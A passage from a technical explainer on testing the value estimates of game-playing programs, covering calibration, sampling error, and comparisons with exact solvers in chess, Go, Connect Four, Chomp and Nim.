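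The same comparison works with many different positions and one game outcome for each. The games must be played by the policy whose values are being estimated, and neither network may have trained on them. Positions from the same game share a result, so the standard error has to be calculated from the number of games, not the number of positions.

Ranking two estimators still does not show how good the better one is. If every position has a value of 0.6, a perfect estimator has an expected mean squared error of 0.24 against outcomes, but the same error is poor if half the positions are certain wins and most of the others are certain losses.

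### Calibration

Outcomes can test a value function's *calibration* in absolute terms. A value function is calibrated if the program wins from 70% of the positions it rates at 0.7, and likewise for every other prediction. To check this, one sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and plots each bin's average outcome against its average prediction. For a calibrated function, the points lie on the diagonal. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this plot, called a *reliability diagram*, and pairs it with a histogram of the number of predictions in each bin.

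The histogram matters because a value function can be calibrated without distinguishing good positions from bad ones. If a program wins 60% of its games, predicting 0.6 for every position puts a single point on the diagonal. The histogram then has only one bar, which shows that every position received the same prediction.

Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a network predicts 0.7 for two equally common kinds of position, one with a true value of 0.5 and the other 0.9. The program wins 70% of these games, so the network looks calibrated, although every prediction is off by 0.2. Comparing it with a second network that predicted 0.5 and 0.9 would reveal the problem, because the second network's mean squared error against outcomes would be 0.17 instead of 0.21. Without a second network, the only way to detect such errors is to plot separate calibration curves for groups of positions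 that might differ.

*The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) evaluates a network that predicts who will win at GuanDan, a Chinese card game for two teams of two. The evaluation includes separate calibration checks for different stages of a match. A separate experiment then keeps the network fixed and tests whether it is useful as a training signal, by starting several self-play runs from the same policy with different rewards.

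The points on a calibration curve are noisy. With 100 games in a bin around 0.7, the average outcome has a standard error of 0.046, so an average anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.79 is compatible with perfect calibration. Using 60 positions from each game would put 6,000 positions in the bin, but still only 100 independent results.

Some programs need calibration only at one end of the scale. In self-play chess, a program can save time by resigning games it evaluates as lost, but a resigned game has no real result to show whether the evaluation was right. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, therefore plays some of these games to the end to estimate how often resigning would be a mistake. If the side that would have resigned lost all of 150 such games, one could be 95% confident that resigning would be a mistake in less than about 2% of them.

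### How many continuations a direct check needs

Averaging the outcomes of continuations sampled from a state directly tests the value predicted for that state. If the true value is 0.6, two standard errors of the average are 0.1 with 96 continuations, 0.05 with 384 and 0.01 with 9,600. Li and colleagues used such averages to detect value flattening. A few hundred continuations per state are enough to detect a large rise or fall in value within an answer, but not to check a critic's estimates to two decimal places.

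The noise in these averages also makes a critic look less accurate than it is, because their variance adds to the squared gap between the average and the prediction. With eight continuations from each state and a true value of 0.6, a perfect critic would appear to have a typical error of 0.17.

To estimate the typical error over many states, two continuations from each are enough. If a prediction is c and the two outcomes are G₁ and G₂, then

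average of (G₁ − c)(G₂ − c) = (v − c)²

because the outcomes are independent, and each differs from c by v − c on average. The outcome variance drops out completely, so this gives the size of the error and not just a ranking. A single product is extremely noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 near a value of 0.6. Over 10,000 states, the standard error falls to 0.0025. A typical error of 0.1, which means a mean squared error of 0.01, would then stand out by four standard errors. The same 20,000 continuations would measure the values of only 52 individual states to within 0.05.

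The states used to test a critic should match how the critic will be used. Li and colleagues found that during ordinary PPO training, a critic's average prediction for an answer became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the share of the variation in its predictions that lay within answers shrank. A test that compared whole answers would have shown steady progress, even though PPO needs the critic to judge the steps inside an answer.

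### Tests against exact answers

In a few games, a computer can work out the correct result of every position, so no sampling is necessary. But these results are values under perfect play, which can differ from the values under the program's own policy, as in the rook-and-bishop ending. Also, most published tests check which move a program chooses, not the value it assigns to a position. A program with inaccurate values can still choose the best move, as long as it gives that move the highest value.

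#### Chess endgames

*Tablebases* store the result under perfect play for every chess position with few pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to test Leela Chess Zero on all three- and four-piece endings where the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table gives the share of moves that were mistakes over about 20.6 million four-piece positions, calculated from their counts.

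| Network | Policy output alone | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.003% |

With the search, the strong network made no mistakes at all in three-piece endings.

These figures provide little evidence about the accuracy of Leela's values, which Haque and colleagues left to future work. But the researchers do report its evaluations of several individual positions, on a scale where a draw is 0 and a win is 1. In an ending with a queen on each side, the network rated a winning move at 0.35 and a drawing move at 0.01. The search quickly found the win, although 0.35 is far below the correct value of 1. Leela with a search almost never spoils a win in this type of ending, so 0.35 was probably also far too low as an estimate of its own results.

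In another position, the network rated a drawing move at 0.91 and two winning moves at 0.85 and 0.39. The value of 0.85 is fairly accurate, but because the drawing move was overrated, the search needed about 12,000 simulations to switch to a winning move. In such a case, the error on the bad move rated highest matters more than the average error over all moves.

#### Go endgames

A solver exists for late Go endgames that split into small, separate regions, but no solver can handle an ordinary game. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used this endgame solver to test KataGo. With its strong network and 100 simulations, KataGo found a correct move in 73.6% of tests on 22 difficult problems from a book, and in 98.3% of tests on 126 positions from perfectly played endgames. The second set was easier, partly because many of its positions had several winning moves.

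KataGo then used 500 simulations per move to play such endgames out against the solver. Starting from the 126 positions, it kept the win 90.8% of the time. A match is a harder test than a single move, because one mistake against a perfect opponent loses the game. As the simulation limit increased from 100 to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell.

One of the book problems has a single winning move, and KataGo rated it below 0.4 even after a very long search. In another, KataGo kept rating losing moves highly. Husna and Müller point out that in theory, winning moves should approach a win rate of 1 and losing moves 0. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) similarly says that a perfect network's win rates should cluster near 0, 0.5 and 1.

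Judged against the solver, KataGo's ratings were badly wrong, but they may still have been reasonable predictions of its own games. If KataGo usually makes a mistake a few moves after the winning move, a rating below 0.4 could be accurate for its own play. The solver can't show whether this is the case, but having KataGo play a few hundred games from the position after that move would.

#### Connect Four, Chomp and Nim

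Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, compared AlphaZero-style programs with exact solvers for Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing blocks of squares from a grid, and whoever takes the corner square loses. They also trained a version whose policy output learned partly from the solver's best moves. The table shows how often each program's moves were optimal, first over 60 complete self-play games and then on a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

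| Game | Standard program, full games | Standard program, random positions | Solver-assisted, full games | Solver-assisted, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 58.9% | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 50.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 40.0% | 100% | 82.9% |

On the larger Chomp board, the solver-assisted program played all 60 games without a mistake but chose wrongly in about a sixth of the random positions. A test on a program's own games covers only the positions the program reaches.

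Kong and colleagues also measured how often results under the program's own policy differed from perfect play. In the standard program's Connect Four games, the solver scored 814 positions as lost for the player to move. That player still won from 117 of them (14.4%) because the opponent later made a mistake.

They describe such results as corrupted training targets, which is correct if the value function is meant to learn perfect play, since the right prediction in all 814 positions is then 0. But the results are sound samples of the value under the program's own policy, for which the right predictions would average at least 0.14. A network that had learned this value perfectly would therefore look inaccurate when compared with the solver, while a network that predicted 0 would look overconfident on a calibration curve.

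The solver-assisted program chose optimal moves more often, but players in its games still won from 17.4% of lost positions. The difference of three percentage points between the programs may be due to chance, since the positions come from only 60 games for each program.

In Nim, players remove counters from heaps, and a simple parity calculation shows who wins with perfect play. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports that on large boards, the value network of an AlphaZero-style program could not evaluate positions better than random guessing. Such a network could still pass a calibration test by giving every position the program's overall win rate, but comparing its estimates with the exact answers for a few dozen positions would be enough to reveal the problem.
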